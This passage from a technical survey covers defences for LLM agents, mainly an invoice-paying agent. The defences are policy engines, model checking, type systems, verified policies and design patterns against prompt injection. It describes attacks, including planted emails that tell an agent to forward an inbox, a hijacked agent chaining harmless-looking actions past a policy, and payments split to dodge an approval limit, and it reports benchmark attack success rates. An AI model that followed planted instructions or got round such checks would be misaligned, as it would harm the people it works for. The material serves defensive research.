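which means that P′ allows nothing that P blocks. Progent applies a narrowing automatically, but any other change needs approval. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, makes the comparison. If P allows payments up to $5,000 and P′ up to $4,000, the solver looks for an amount that is at most $4,000 but more than $5,000. None exists, so P′ is a narrowing. A policy that drops one permission and adds another still needs approval.

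In an example by Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email from Alice asks for:

1. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, to be posted on Slack. The model proposes allowing three more tools, which needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing posts only to that name, and Progent applies this narrowing automatically.
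4. One of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this misleads the model into proposing the email tool, Progent asks for approval again, and the approver can refuse.

For agents using GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on usefulness. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate on AgentDojo was already only 6.8% without Progent, and Progent reduced it to 0.5%.

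The low attack success rates come from the model's ability to write sensible policies. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every change that needed approval, so the solver's verdicts never stopped anything, and the results don't measure how well it protects an agent. The model's first policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every change that needed approval, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of proposed changes needed approval.

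Villa and colleagues describe a fourth system, ControlValve. Before the agent starts, a model creates a graph of which actions may follow which, along with written conditions for each step. During the run, ordinary software checks that each action follows the graph, and then a model judges whether the action meets the conditions. Villa and colleagues compare designs and give no success rates for ControlValve.

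| System | Who writes the policy | When the policy can change | Does a model take part in the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | People, or a model whose rules people review | Before the run | Only if a rule asks the model to reconsider |
| Conseca | A model, from trusted information | Not after the task begins | No |
| Progent | A model, within any fixed rules people add | During the run, with approval for anything but a narrowing | No |
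| ControlValve | A model | Not after planning | Yes, after a software check |

A follow-up request raises the same problem. Christodorescu and colleagues consider an agent that has just commented on a GitLab issue and must then summarise it. The harness could clear the context and have a model write a new policy, which is secure but discards everything the agent has learned. If the harness keeps the context, an outsider's text may influence the model as it writes the new policy. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend policy languages that software can analyse to calculate how a new policy changes the agent's permissions. Progent does this for individual tool calls by comparing policies.

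### When the model writes a bad policy

A policy check can enforce its rules perfectly and still allow an attack if a model wrote the rules badly. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for household robots. Nearly everything the rules flagged was dangerous (95.56% precision), but they missed about 29% of the dangerous cases (70.96% recall). A person who reads only the rules may not notice that one is missing.

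Villa and colleagues are particularly critical of Conseca because it uses a language model to protect a language model. They argue that a hijacked agent, even with no influence over Conseca's policy, could predict what the policy will allow and choose a series of harmless-looking actions that together do harm. They also worry that ControlValve's model may draw a graph that allows too much and stays in force for the whole task. For Progent, they suggest that a separate model evaluate policy changes in isolation from the agent.

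A more reliable safeguard is to have people write the few most important rules and prevent the model from overriding them. Progent supports this with fixed policies that it checks first, and a task policy can't permit anything a fixed policy forbids. For the invoice agent, a fixed policy could forbid payments to accounts outside the supplier file.

The company has to write the limits in its fixed policy as explicit prohibitions, because Progent leaves any call that the fixed policy neither allows nor forbids to the task policy. A fixed policy that only lists permitted tools therefore doesn't stop the model from permitting others in the task policy. Shi and colleagues describe the guarantee as though the combined policies could never allow more than the fixed one, but the procedure they give doesn't ensure that.

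Conseca gives a plain-language reason for every rule, which makes review easier. However, the reason may describe a stricter rule than the one the software enforces. In an example from Tsai and Bagdasarian, the agent may delete only files whose path matches `/tmp/.*`, and the stated reason is that it should remove only temporary files. The pattern also matches `/tmp/../home/alice/report.txt`. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so the rule would let the agent delete a report from Alice's home folder.

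### Clicks, commands and where to put the check

As the file path example shows, some tools are too basic for meaningful rules. A rule about `pay_invoice` can refer to a supplier and an amount, but a rule about clicks and keystrokes in a browser cannot. Rules about shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system, are similarly limited. Blocking the delete command doesn't stop the agent from writing a short program that deletes the same files.

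One approach is to check the agent's actions at a later point, where their meaning is clearer. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which applies rules to the messages that the browser sends to a website. A payment leaves the browser as a message to the bank, whatever the agent clicked. The website's developers supply information about what the messages mean, so the method works best when they cooperate. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to write such rules automatically from a user's request.

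A company can block some of the routes an agent might take around a rule. NVIDIA's OpenShell, as Luo and Leon-Garcia describe it, runs an agent in an isolated environment with a policy file. The file determines which local files, credentials and outside networks the agent can use, and which models receive its requests. Such a policy could block the invoice agent from the bank's website, so that it couldn't avoid the rule on `pay_invoice` by paying through a browser. The company would still need that rule, because network rules can't check whether a payment matches its order.

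What a permission check covers depends on where it is placed, as Progent's two ways of connecting to an agent show. A company can redirect the agent's connections through Progent without changing the agent's code, but this misses any tools built into the agent. Adding Progent to the agent's code takes only a few lines and covers the built-in tools too. Neither method protects against another program that can reach a payment system directly, so OpenAI recommends that the system affected by an action also check authorisation itself.

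Luo and Leon-Garcia propose separating two kinds of check in applications with many agents. One component examines the messages and tool calls that pass between agents, tools and data. Another controls changes to the application, such as adding an agent or giving it a new tool. Without the second component, an agent that follows every rule about tool calls might still add an agent with broader permissions than its own.

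### Two payments that are each allowed

Some rules have to take earlier actions into account. Suppose the company owes $8,000 on an order for office furniture. Under the payment rule, a single payment of $8,000 would need a manager's approval because it exceeds $5,000. But the agent could make two payments of $4,000 instead. Each is below the limit and within the unpaid balance, so the policy engine allows both without a manager's approval.

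The agent needn't be malicious to do this. It might split the payment because a refusal told it that the amount was too high. The company can fix this case by changing the last condition in the rule:

```
if o.already_paid + amount > 5000:      ask a manager
```

The second payment now goes to a manager for approval because the total would reach $8,000. The engine still checks one call at a time, but it uses the order record to account for earlier payments.

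Two agents working at once could still defeat this version. If both read the record before either pays, each finds no payment and goes ahead. The engine therefore has to check the total and record the new payment in one uninterrupted step.

Company records don't always contain the history that a rule needs. Suppose engineers give the agent a tool for updating suppliers' bank details. Updating an account is sometimes right, and so is paying an approved supplier. Doing both within a week is what a fraudster would want. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies a logic that can express such conditions about data and time. For every supplier s,

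pay(s) → ¬ ◆[0, 7 days] change_account(s)

Here ◆[0, 7 days] means "at some point in the past seven days", so the rule forbids the agent from paying a supplier whose account it has changed in that time. The paper describes AgentSpec and Progent as systems that check individual calls. It presents rules over whole traces as an addition to them. In Progent, the model could propose removing the payment permission after an account change, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

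*Sapien* (2026) describes permitted sequences with a form of regular expression, a standard notation for patterns. A simplified version for the invoice agent would be

( look_up_order(o) · pay_invoice(o) )*

The dot means "followed by" and the star means "any number of times". Sapien allows a call only if the trace so far, with that call added, could be the beginning of a permitted sequence. After looking up PO-4471, for example, the agent may pay against PO-4471 but not against PO-5002. Since an agent might handle two orders at once, the language also has an operator for sequences that overlap. A policy can also leave parts to be generated during the run and have a language model judge conditions written in ordinary language, but both options bring back the risk of model errors.

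A monitor for sequences also has to allow unfinished work that is still acceptable, such as an invoice for which only the first of two payments has been made. The system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) therefore blocks a call only when the call would break a rule in a way no later action could repair. After the run, it can check the complete trace and detect that the second payment is missing.

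*VIGIL* (2026) uses a solver for similar checks. When a trace breaks a rule, the solver identifies the call responsible, which helps staff find the cause.

Tripathi and colleagues apply rules over sequences of actions to cost. An agent might spend its whole budget on research and produce nothing usable. When the agent has spent much of its budget without saving any work, their system restricts it to actions that produce something lasting, such as a draft or a partial result. As Schneider showed for monitors in general, the system can block other actions but can't force the agent to produce a good draft.

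Lotfi and colleagues give examples of sequences of actions that cause harm without an attacker. A hospital's agent might discharge several patients early, each for a good reason, but together the discharges might violate a requirement about how long the hospital observes patients. A telecom agent might repeatedly move capacity away from emergency services, with each change passing its own check, until their service can't recover within the required time.

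They also point out that people write today's rules about sequences by hand, usually for a single agent. Nobody derives the rules systematically from the regulations the agent is supposed to follow, so a forbidden sequence no one thought of goes undetected. Harmful combinations across several agents are even harder to catch. If one agent changes Harlow Paper's bank account and another pays the next invoice, a monitor that keeps a separate trace for each agent will find nothing wrong with either.

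## What can be proved or measured before an agent is deployed?

Before deployment, engineers can prove that the software around an agent enforces certain rules, and that a program the agent has written obeys them. These proofs cover every input their assumptions allow, including an attacker's. Engineers cannot prove that the language model will behave well, so they measure how often it fails in tests, and the results apply only to conditions like those tested.

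### Proofs about the model itself

A language model is a very large neural network, a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Researchers can prove some facts about small networks, such as one that reads the digits on scanned invoices. A verifier can take a scan of an 8 and prove that the network still reads 8 if the brightness of every pixel changes by up to 2%. The verifier replaces each pixel's value with a range and calculates the range of every later number. For example, if one unit computes max(0, 3a − 2b), with a between 0.4 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, its output must lie between 0.8 and 1.3. The network picks the digit with the highest score, so the proof succeeds if the lowest possible score for 8 is above the highest possible score for every other digit.

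This does not work for a language model's behaviour. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, and in a network with billions of internal numbers they become too wide to prove anything useful. More precise methods take far too long. The property to prove is also unclear. A 2% change in an image's brightness is easy to define, but an attacker's email is not a slightly altered copy of an honest one, and nobody has a formula for whether an email will persuade the model to make a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy.

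Useful proofs about agents therefore assume nothing about the model. They show that the surrounding software prevents the bad outcome whatever action the model proposes.

### Model checking an invoice agent

Model checking works on software with a limited number of states. A program called a model checker explores every state the software can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. The "model" here is a simplified description of the software, not a language model.

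The table describes what can happen to one invoice.

| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| New | The agent looks something up (stays New), the invoice passes the payment rule (Matched), or the agent hands it to the accounts staff (Staff) |
| Matched | The agent sends a payment request (Sent) |
| Sent | A confirmation arrives (Paid), or no reply arrives and the agent tries again (Matched) |
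| Paid | Nothing |
| Staff | Nothing |

The description also counts how many times money has left the bank for this invoice. The network may lose a request before the money moves, or lose the confirmation afterwards.

One safety property is that the company never pays an invoice twice:

AG(payments ≤ 1)

A means "on every possible run" and G means "at every step". The checker finds a violation and prints the steps that lead to it. The invoice goes from New to Matched to Sent and the payment goes out, but the confirmation is lost, so the agent tries again and pays a second time.

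Engineers can fix this by having the payment system record invoice numbers and ignore a repeated request. The invoice can then reach only seven combinations of state and payment count: New, Staff, Matched and Sent with no payment, and Matched, Sent and Paid with one payment. None has two payments, so the property holds on every run, however long.

The second property is that every invoice eventually gets dealt with:

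AG(New → AF(Paid or Staff))

F means "eventually". The checker finds a violation here too, because the agent could go on looking things up forever. The engineers can add a limit of 20 steps, after which the harness hands the invoice to the staff. The description must now include a step counter, which increases the number of states to check to at most 168. The staff could now receive an invoice the company has already paid, because the limit ran out while the agent was waiting for a confirmation. They would have to check with the bank before paying it.

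Schneider's result implies that a monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce this second property. A model checker can still prove the property because it examines the design rather than a single run.

The table represents the language model only as a choice between possible steps. The checker tries every choice, so both results also hold for a hijacked agent. The results do not ensure that the agent quotes the right order number, because the table contains no order numbers. They also assume that the real software behaves as described in the table.

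The number of states grows quickly with the number of invoices. Twenty invoices in progress at once, with seven combinations each, give 7^20 states, or about 80 quadrillion. Engineers can check a single invoice on its own if invoices don't affect each other, but with a shared daily limit of $20,000, they do.

### Thirty properties for agents that delegate

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) applies this kind of logic to agents that hand work to others. It describes a "host agent" that receives a user's request, splits it into sub-tasks, gives these to other agents or tools, and combines the results. It also describes the life cycle of a sub-task, with states such as "awaiting dependency", "in progress", "failed" and "retry scheduled".

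The paper defines 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the life cycle. Some are safety properties. For example, a sub-task may become "completed" only if it was "in progress". Others require that something eventually happens, such as a response to every user request.

Allegrini and colleagues specify these properties but do not report running a model checker on them. They leave to future work both deriving the descriptions from real code and checking that code for violations. Under one security property, the host agent may call an outside agent or tool only after a validation module has approved it, and they assume this module works correctly.

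Running a checker would have been worthwhile, because some of the properties conflict. Suppose the host agent splits a request into "look up the order" and "pay the invoice", and the order system is down for good. The look-up ends in the permanent state "error". One property forbids starting the payment before the look-up has completed, so the payment never starts. Another requires the host agent to start every sub-task eventually, and a third lets it answer the user only after it has started them all. The user would therefore never hear that the look-up failed, which breaks the property that every request gets a response. These properties can all hold only if no sub-task that others depend on ever fails permanently.

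### Rejecting a program before it runs

Some agents write a short program instead of requesting one tool call at a time. Software can examine the program before it runs, which is called static analysis. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) does this with types. A type is a label for a kind of value, such as a number or a date, and a type checker rejects programs that use a value where its type doesn't fit.

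Their system, ELBA, uses the programming language Haskell, in which a program's type also shows what effects it may have, such as writing files or using the network. For the invoice agent, engineers could supply two functions:

```
match_order :: Invoice -> PayIO (Maybe MatchedInvoice)
pay         :: MatchedInvoice -> PayIO ()
```

In the first line, `match_order` takes an invoice and may return a `MatchedInvoice`. In the second, `pay` accepts only a `MatchedInvoice`. The engineers' library hides the code that creates a `MatchedInvoice`, so a program can get one only by calling `match_order`. `PayIO` covers only the effects of these two functions.

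When the agent has to act, ELBA works as follows:

1. It gives the model the task, the available functions and the type that the program must have.
2. The model writes a program.
3. The type checker examines it. If it fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.
4. If it passes, ELBA runs it.

A program that tries to pay an unmatched invoice, or to send data over the network directly, fails at step 3, before it does anything. A program can also request another program from the model once it has read some data, so the agent doesn't have to plan everything in advance. The new program must also pass the type checker and cannot have wider permissions than the first.

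Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the type system guarantees for every program that passes the type checker also holds for programs that call a language model in this way. The proof replaces each call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the answer and runs it. The result is an ordinary program that passes the checker, so the guarantee already applies to it. The guarantee holds whatever program the model returns, even a malicious one.

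The other assumptions concern the software. The whole application has to be written in Haskell, and the agent may use only a safe subset of it, because the full language has ways around its own type system. The engineers' library also has to be correct. If `match_order` accepts an invoice that matches no order, the type checker will let the agent pay it.

Zhou and colleagues tested such types on an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries fetched from a trusted database. None of its 925 citations had invented details, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. The types do not ensure that a citation is relevant.

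ELBA was also tested on the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, where most of the protection came from checks during the run. The type checker ensured that programs used a library that labels data, and the library blocked forbidden actions when programs attempted them. The library applied the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it has read.

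Standard attacks failed against all four models tested, even with the policies off. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case, in which any part of the agent that read a planted instruction was forced to carry it out. In this simulation, between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded without the policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them.

The main drawback was that ELBA completed fewer tasks with the policies on. With no attack, it completed 14 to 18 of the 21 tasks without the policies and 8 to 10 with them. CaMeL, which also tracks where data came from, completed 4 to 6 with its policies on. Type checking itself added little overhead. The model had to rewrite a program about once in every eight runs, and it failed to produce an acceptable one in 0.26% of runs. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it queries the model again after reading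 data.

### Proving that a policy does what it should

A type checker proves fairly simple facts. A program verifier can prove more detailed ones, such as that a payment rule never approves more than the unpaid balance. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, use a verifier on the policy itself. A user describes a rule in ordinary language, and a language model writes both a policy function and a set of conditions that the function must meet. For the invoice agent, the result might be:

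```
def allow(amount, unpaid, on_file):
    # Before: amount > 0
    # After:  if the answer is True, then
    #         amount <= unpaid and on_file
    return on_file and amount <= unpaid
```

The verifier, a program called Nagini, tries to prove that the second condition holds at the end whenever the first holds at the start. If the model had written "or" instead of "and" in the last line, the proof would fail, because an invoice for $4,600 from a supplier on file, against an unpaid balance of $1,840, would be a counterexample. VeriGuard returns such errors to the model, which corrects the function or the conditions. A successful proof covers every possible amount, not just those that somebody tested.

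The proof does not cover two steps that a language model performs. The first is writing the conditions. If the user asked for a limit on daily payments and the model left it out, the proof would be valid but would not cover that limit. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the user has to check the conditions. The second is filling in `amount`, `unpaid` and `on_file` from the agent's data while the agent runs. If a malicious email makes the model fill in $1,840 for a payment of $4,600, the verified function will approve the payment. The company could avoid this by having ordinary software take the three values from the proposed call and the company's own records.

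The table gives results from Agent Security Bench, averaged over four types of attack. The "judge" is a language model that decides whether an action breaks the policy without using a policy function or a proof.

| Agent's model | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack, with judge | Tasks completed under attack, with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
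| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 61.7% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 70.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 99.8% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

No attack succeeded against either VeriGuard or the judge, but the agent completed more of its work with VeriGuard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate fell to 0% before they added the verifier. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the proof stopped any attacks, although the proof might stop attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

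Protection also depends on how the agent's software uses the verdict, because even a policy with a proof can't stop an agent that is allowed to go ahead after a violation. When VeriGuard only reported the violation to the agent and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded.

### Calculating the chance of a wrong payment

For the decisions that no rule covers, a company has to work with failure rates. Suppose the invoice agent proposes a wrong payment for 2% of invoices, and a checker, perhaps another language model, misses 5% of these. The chance that a given invoice leads to a wrong payment is

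0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Over 1,000 invoices, the chance of at least one wrong payment is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

if the invoices are independent of each other. A company with 50,000 invoices a year should expect about 50 wrong payments.

A probabilistic model handles more complicated cases. It is a state machine with a probability on each step, and a program can calculate the chance of ever reaching a bad state. For example, suppose that when the checker rejects a wrong payment, the agent proposes another wrong one half the time and otherwise hands the invoice to the staff. Let x be the chance that a wrong payment eventually gets through:

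x = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × x

This gives x ≈ 9.5%, so letting the agent try again almost doubles the checker's miss rate. The chance of at least one wrong payment in 1,000 invoices rises from 63% to about 85%.

By comparison, a fixed rule in the payment system can reject any payment that goes to an account not on file or exceeds the unpaid balance. Suppose that three quarters of the wrong payments do one or the other. The rule stops all of these, provided that the company's records are right. The other quarter might be payments for goods that never arrived, which only the checker can catch. The table assumes that the agent does not try again after a rejection.

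| Protection | Expected wrong payments per 1,000 invoices | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Almost 100% |
| Checker | 1 | 63% |
| Rule and checker | 0.25 | 22% |

These calculations require the checker's miss rate on the mistakes this agent makes. That rate may be far above 5% if the agent and the checker use the same language model and make errors on the same invoices.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two agents fail together. In 18,000 test missions, one agent handed its work to another, and a program scored both. When both ran on the same small Mistral model, they both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Independent agents with the same measured failure rate, roughly 39%, would have both failed on only about a quarter of such missions. Part of the overlap may come from the handoff, since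 the second agent works with what the first passes on. But changing the second agent's model reduced the overlap significantly. Using a model from another vendor did not reduce it further.

A company that uses a language model to check its agent should at least use a different model from the one the agent runs on, and should measure how often the checker misses the agent's real mistakes.

### Agent Behavioral Contracts

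An earlier paper by Bhardwaj, *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026), proposes a more general way to state how reliable an agent must be. A contract lists what must be true at the start, rules the agent must follow, limits on its tools and spending, and ways to recover from a violation. Breaking a hard rule, such as "never pay an account that is not on file", breaches the contract at once. The agent may break a soft rule, such as "record a reason for every payment", if it recovers quickly.

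An agent meets the contract at level (p, δ, k) if two conditions each hold with probability at least p. The agent must break no hard rule during a session, and whenever the share of soft rules it satisfies falls below 1 − δ, it must bring the share back to at least 1 − δ within k steps. This is a reasonable definition, and a company can estimate both probabilities from tests.

The framework's theorems are less useful than they sound. One concerns "drift", a score from 0 to 1 for how far the agent has moved from its normal behaviour. According to the theorem, average drift stays below 1 if the agent recovers faster than it drifts. This guarantees almost nothing, because the score cannot exceed 1 anyway. The formula also gives the average level of drift, which would be more informative, but only if real agents drift as the equation assumes.

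Another theorem calculates the reliability of a chain of agents by multiplying the reliabilities of the individual agents, which assumes that they fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that the earlier paper never tested this assumption, and their own experiment contradicts it. If every agent has to succeed, multiplying underestimates the chain's reliability, as it does when errors cluster within one agent's task. But if one agent is meant to catch another's failures or take over from it, multiplying overestimates the system's reliability.

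Individual agents' success rates alone may not guarantee that a chain of them ever succeeds. For example, four agents that each succeed 75% of the time might never all succeed on the same task. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore measure how often groups of agents succeed together and calculate the lowest reliability consistent with those measurements. For one chain of four agents, the guaranteed reliability was about 25% when they measured pairs and 41% when they also measured groups of three.

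Companies should also check which definition of (p, δ, k) a product uses. The testing framework *AgentAssay* (2026) describes it as a success rate above p over k observations in a row, with drift below δ. An agent could meet that definition without meeting Bhardwaj's.

### What 300 clean trials show

A test first needs a definition of success, which for an agent is rarely one fixed answer. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends listing a class of acceptable outcomes. If Harlow Paper bills for six missing boxes, the invoice agent might ask for a corrected invoice or refer the matter to staff, and either should count as a success.

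Suppose a company then runs the agent on 300 invoices and finds no failures. The true failure rate need not be zero. If it is q, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − q)^300. This falls to 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If an agent completes 300 test trials without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. An agent that fails more often than that would pass such a test less than one time in 20. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n, so showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials, and below one in a million takes about three million. A single failure in the 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

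The trials have to be independent, and choosing the invoices at random from the company's real ones makes the result apply to its ordinary work. Running 30 invoices ten times each is weaker evidence than running 300 different ones. If the outcome depends entirely on the invoice, the company has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 9.5%.

Repeating the test until it succeeds also invalidates the bound. If engineers try ten versions of the agent's instructions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one version gets through 300 trials without a failure. They should test the chosen version again on new invoices. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn about the similar mistake of watching the results come in and stopping when they look good, and describe statistical methods that allow for this.

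### Attackers and updates

The 1% bound applies to the average failure rate over ordinary invoices, so it doesn't cover invoices that an attacker writes. Suppose a certain phrase makes the agent pay any amount, and the phrase occurs by chance in one honest email out of ten million. A trial on 300 emails will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every email and raise the failure rate on those emails to 100%.

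Testing an agent with 300 attacks instead of 300 invoices helps, but the bound applies only to attacks from the same source. A better attacker can succeed far more often, as Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 5 showed.

The bound also stops applying when the model is updated, because the company tested the old model. The new one may be better on average and still fail on invoices that the old one handled correctly. Bhardwaj and colleagues state that their certificates don't carry over to a new model, a different mix of tasks or a different arrangement of agents. After any of these changes, the company has to run the trials again.

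An agent can change even without an update. Barke and Murali point out that ordinary program analysis assumes a program stays the same after it is analysed, but an agent may revise its own memory, plans and instructions. After saving notes about suppliers for a month, the invoice agent works from a different context from the one it had when the company tested it.

None of this affects the proofs about the state machine and the typed payment function, because they don't depend on what the model does. But the proofs stop applying when someone changes the software. If an engineer gives the agent a second way to pay, someone has to run the model checker on the new design.

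## How do engineers build an agent with predictable behaviour?

Engineers make an agent predictable mainly by giving the language model fewer decisions. They write the known steps of the task as ordinary code, use the model only where inputs vary too much for code, and design the surrounding software to limit the harm a wrong output can do.

### Which steps need a model

On most mornings the invoice agent chooses the same steps: read the email, look up the order, look up the supplier, pay. A programmer can write that sequence once, and then no email can change it. The model keeps three jobs:

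- It reads the supplier's email and extracts the invoice number, the order number and the total.
- It sorts the email into a category, such as "invoice", "correction" or "question".
- It summarises anything unusual for the accounts staff.

Ordinary code does the rest, including making the payment and entering it in the ledger, the company's record of what it owes and has paid. The company loses some flexibility. For example, an invoice that covers two orders goes to the staff unless somebody has written code for that case.

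Strictly speaking, the result is a workflow, not an agent, because the model no longer chooses the actions, but companies use "agent" for both. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found structured workflows in 16 of its 20 case studies. In its survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for fewer than 10 steps before they needed a person, and 47% for fewer than five. The teams said they limited autonomy to keep control. These figures show what companies preferred in 2025, when models were weaker, but not whether workflows fail less often.

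PayPal builds shopping assistants this way. In *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows*, Daunis (2025) separates tools, which the model may choose, from functions, which the workflow calls at fixed points. In the invoice agent, `pay_invoice` should be a function so that the model cannot request it. Daunis, who works at PayPal, reports that running the workflow adds less than 100 milliseconds.

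Some steps may not need a language model. Benthall and Clark (2025) argue in *Validity Is What You Need* that once a company can properly test whether its application works, it can often replace the large model with something simpler and faster. They argue from experience and report no test results. For example, if Harlow Paper's invoices always have the same layout, a short script can read the total.

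### What each design pattern gives up

For the steps that still need a model, engineers have to choose how outside text reaches it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six structures, all based on the principle that after an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

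| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What malicious text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Requests that nobody foresaw, and any reaction to results | Trigger a listed action, if the text is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Changing the plan after reading | Change what goes into the planned calls |
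| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | Everything that doesn't fit the restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Two models | A model with tools handles outside text only as named variables, and a model without tools reads it | Plans that depend on the wording of the text | Falsify the contents of a variable |
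| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program before outside data arrives | Steps that nobody could plan in advance | Falsify the data that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that fit the way the user asked | Influence the step before the deletion |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how the patterns would apply to ten applications, but they don't measure how many attacks succeed or how many tasks agents can no longer complete because of the patterns. The closest evidence on lost tasks comes from measurements of CaMeL, which follows the code-then-execute pattern.

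A fixed plan does not fully protect an agent from planted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits itself to two harmless commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Planted text can still get it to find confidential files and move them to a public drive. Similarly, if the invoice agent had a fixed plan, the email could still influence the amount.

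Map-reduce suits the invoice agent better. A fresh copy of the model, with no tools, reads each email and fills in a form:

```
category:        invoice | correction | question | other
invoice_number:  at most 20 letters, digits or hyphens
order_number:    one of this supplier's open orders, or none
total:           a number
```

Software rejects any answer that doesn't fit the form, and ordinary code processes the rest. A malicious invoice can misstate its own fields, but it can't change another supplier's invoice or choose a bank account. The form has no field for a sentence such as "this replaces last week's invoice", so the email is labelled a "correction" and a person reads it.

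Replies to suppliers can follow the action-selector pattern. The software picks one of a few standard letters, such as a request for a corrected invoice, so no text written by a model leaves the company. Suppliers with complicated questions have to wait for a person to answer.

Even this design doesn't meet the principle literally, because a supplier's email still triggers a payment. No agent that pays invoices unaided could avoid that. But the email can only trigger a payment the company has already agreed to in a purchase order.

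### Tools, network access and the execution environment

The reading model has no tools, but the software around it opens files from strangers, and a malicious PDF can exploit a bug in the program that reads it. Engineers can run that program in a sandbox, an execution environment that restricts what a program can read, change and contact. The PDF reader needs only one file, with no network connection or credentials, and the harness can discard the sandbox after each email. The rest of the invoice agent needs to contact only the mail server, the order system, the supplier file, the payment system, the ledger and the model's provider, so the network can block every other address.

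OpenAI advises companies to review tools together as well as individually. For example, an agent with a command line and unrestricted network access can bypass most rules applied at higher levels.

General-purpose commands can also do more than their names suggest. The Unix command `find`, for example, can run code on every file it finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest replacing it with a tool that can only search.

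A sandbox does not stop data from leaving by a permitted route. If the agent may write to suppliers, the sandbox will not block a letter that contains a competitor's prices. Restricting the agent to the standard letters prevents this. The advice on sandboxes is based on long practice with ordinary software, and neither source measures how much sandboxing helps with agents.

### Previews and safe repetition

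A preview shows what an action would change before it runs. For a payment, it might show the amount, the account and the balance left on the order. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a work-order system for shops in which 25 of 85 tools offer a preview. A preview can go out of date, so the payment system has to apply its rule again when it pays.

Pan and Hou compared their tools with conventional ones on 50 tasks, using the same model. With their tools, the agent completed 44 tasks instead of 32 and needed a person's help on three instead of 11. Average delay rose from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds, and the amount of text the model processed rose by 37%. The test changed many things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of previews. Much of the gain probably came from tools that accept "downtown branch" instead of an exact identifier, because invented identifiers caused 14 errors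 with the conventional tools and two with the new ones. Pan and Hou built the system themselves, and nobody else has repeated the test.

A payment system that ignores repeated requests usually recognises them by an idempotency key, a label that the harness attaches to a request. If a second request has the same key, the system returns the first result.

In Pan and Hou's system, software builds the key from selected fields of the request and stores it for 24 hours by default. If the invoice agent's key consisted of the supplier and the amount, a second honest invoice for $1,840 on the same day would go unpaid. If the key included a description written by the model, a retry with different wording would pay the same invoice twice. A key made from the supplier and the invoice number would be better. A retry on the third day would still go through because the key would have expired, so the payment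 system should also check the order's unpaid balance.

### A payment without a ledger entry

Suppose the agent pays Harlow Paper and the ledger then fails to answer:

```
09:14:02  pay_invoice   HARLOW-20931   $1,840   confirmed
09:14:03  post_ledger   HARLOW-20931   $1,840   no reply
```

The ledger may have failed, it may have made the entry and lost the reply, or it may still be working on the request. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe three mistakes that software can make when it doesn't know an outcome. In this case they would look like this:

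- It repeats the work. If the harness starts the whole task again and the payment has no key, Harlow gets $1,840 twice.
- It assumes success. The harness closes the invoice, but the ledger still shows a debt of $1,840, which somebody may later pay.
- It reverses blindly. The harness cancels a ledger entry that may not exist, and the books are then wrong in the other direction.

The payment itself was correct, so the harness should leave it alone and finish the ledger entry:

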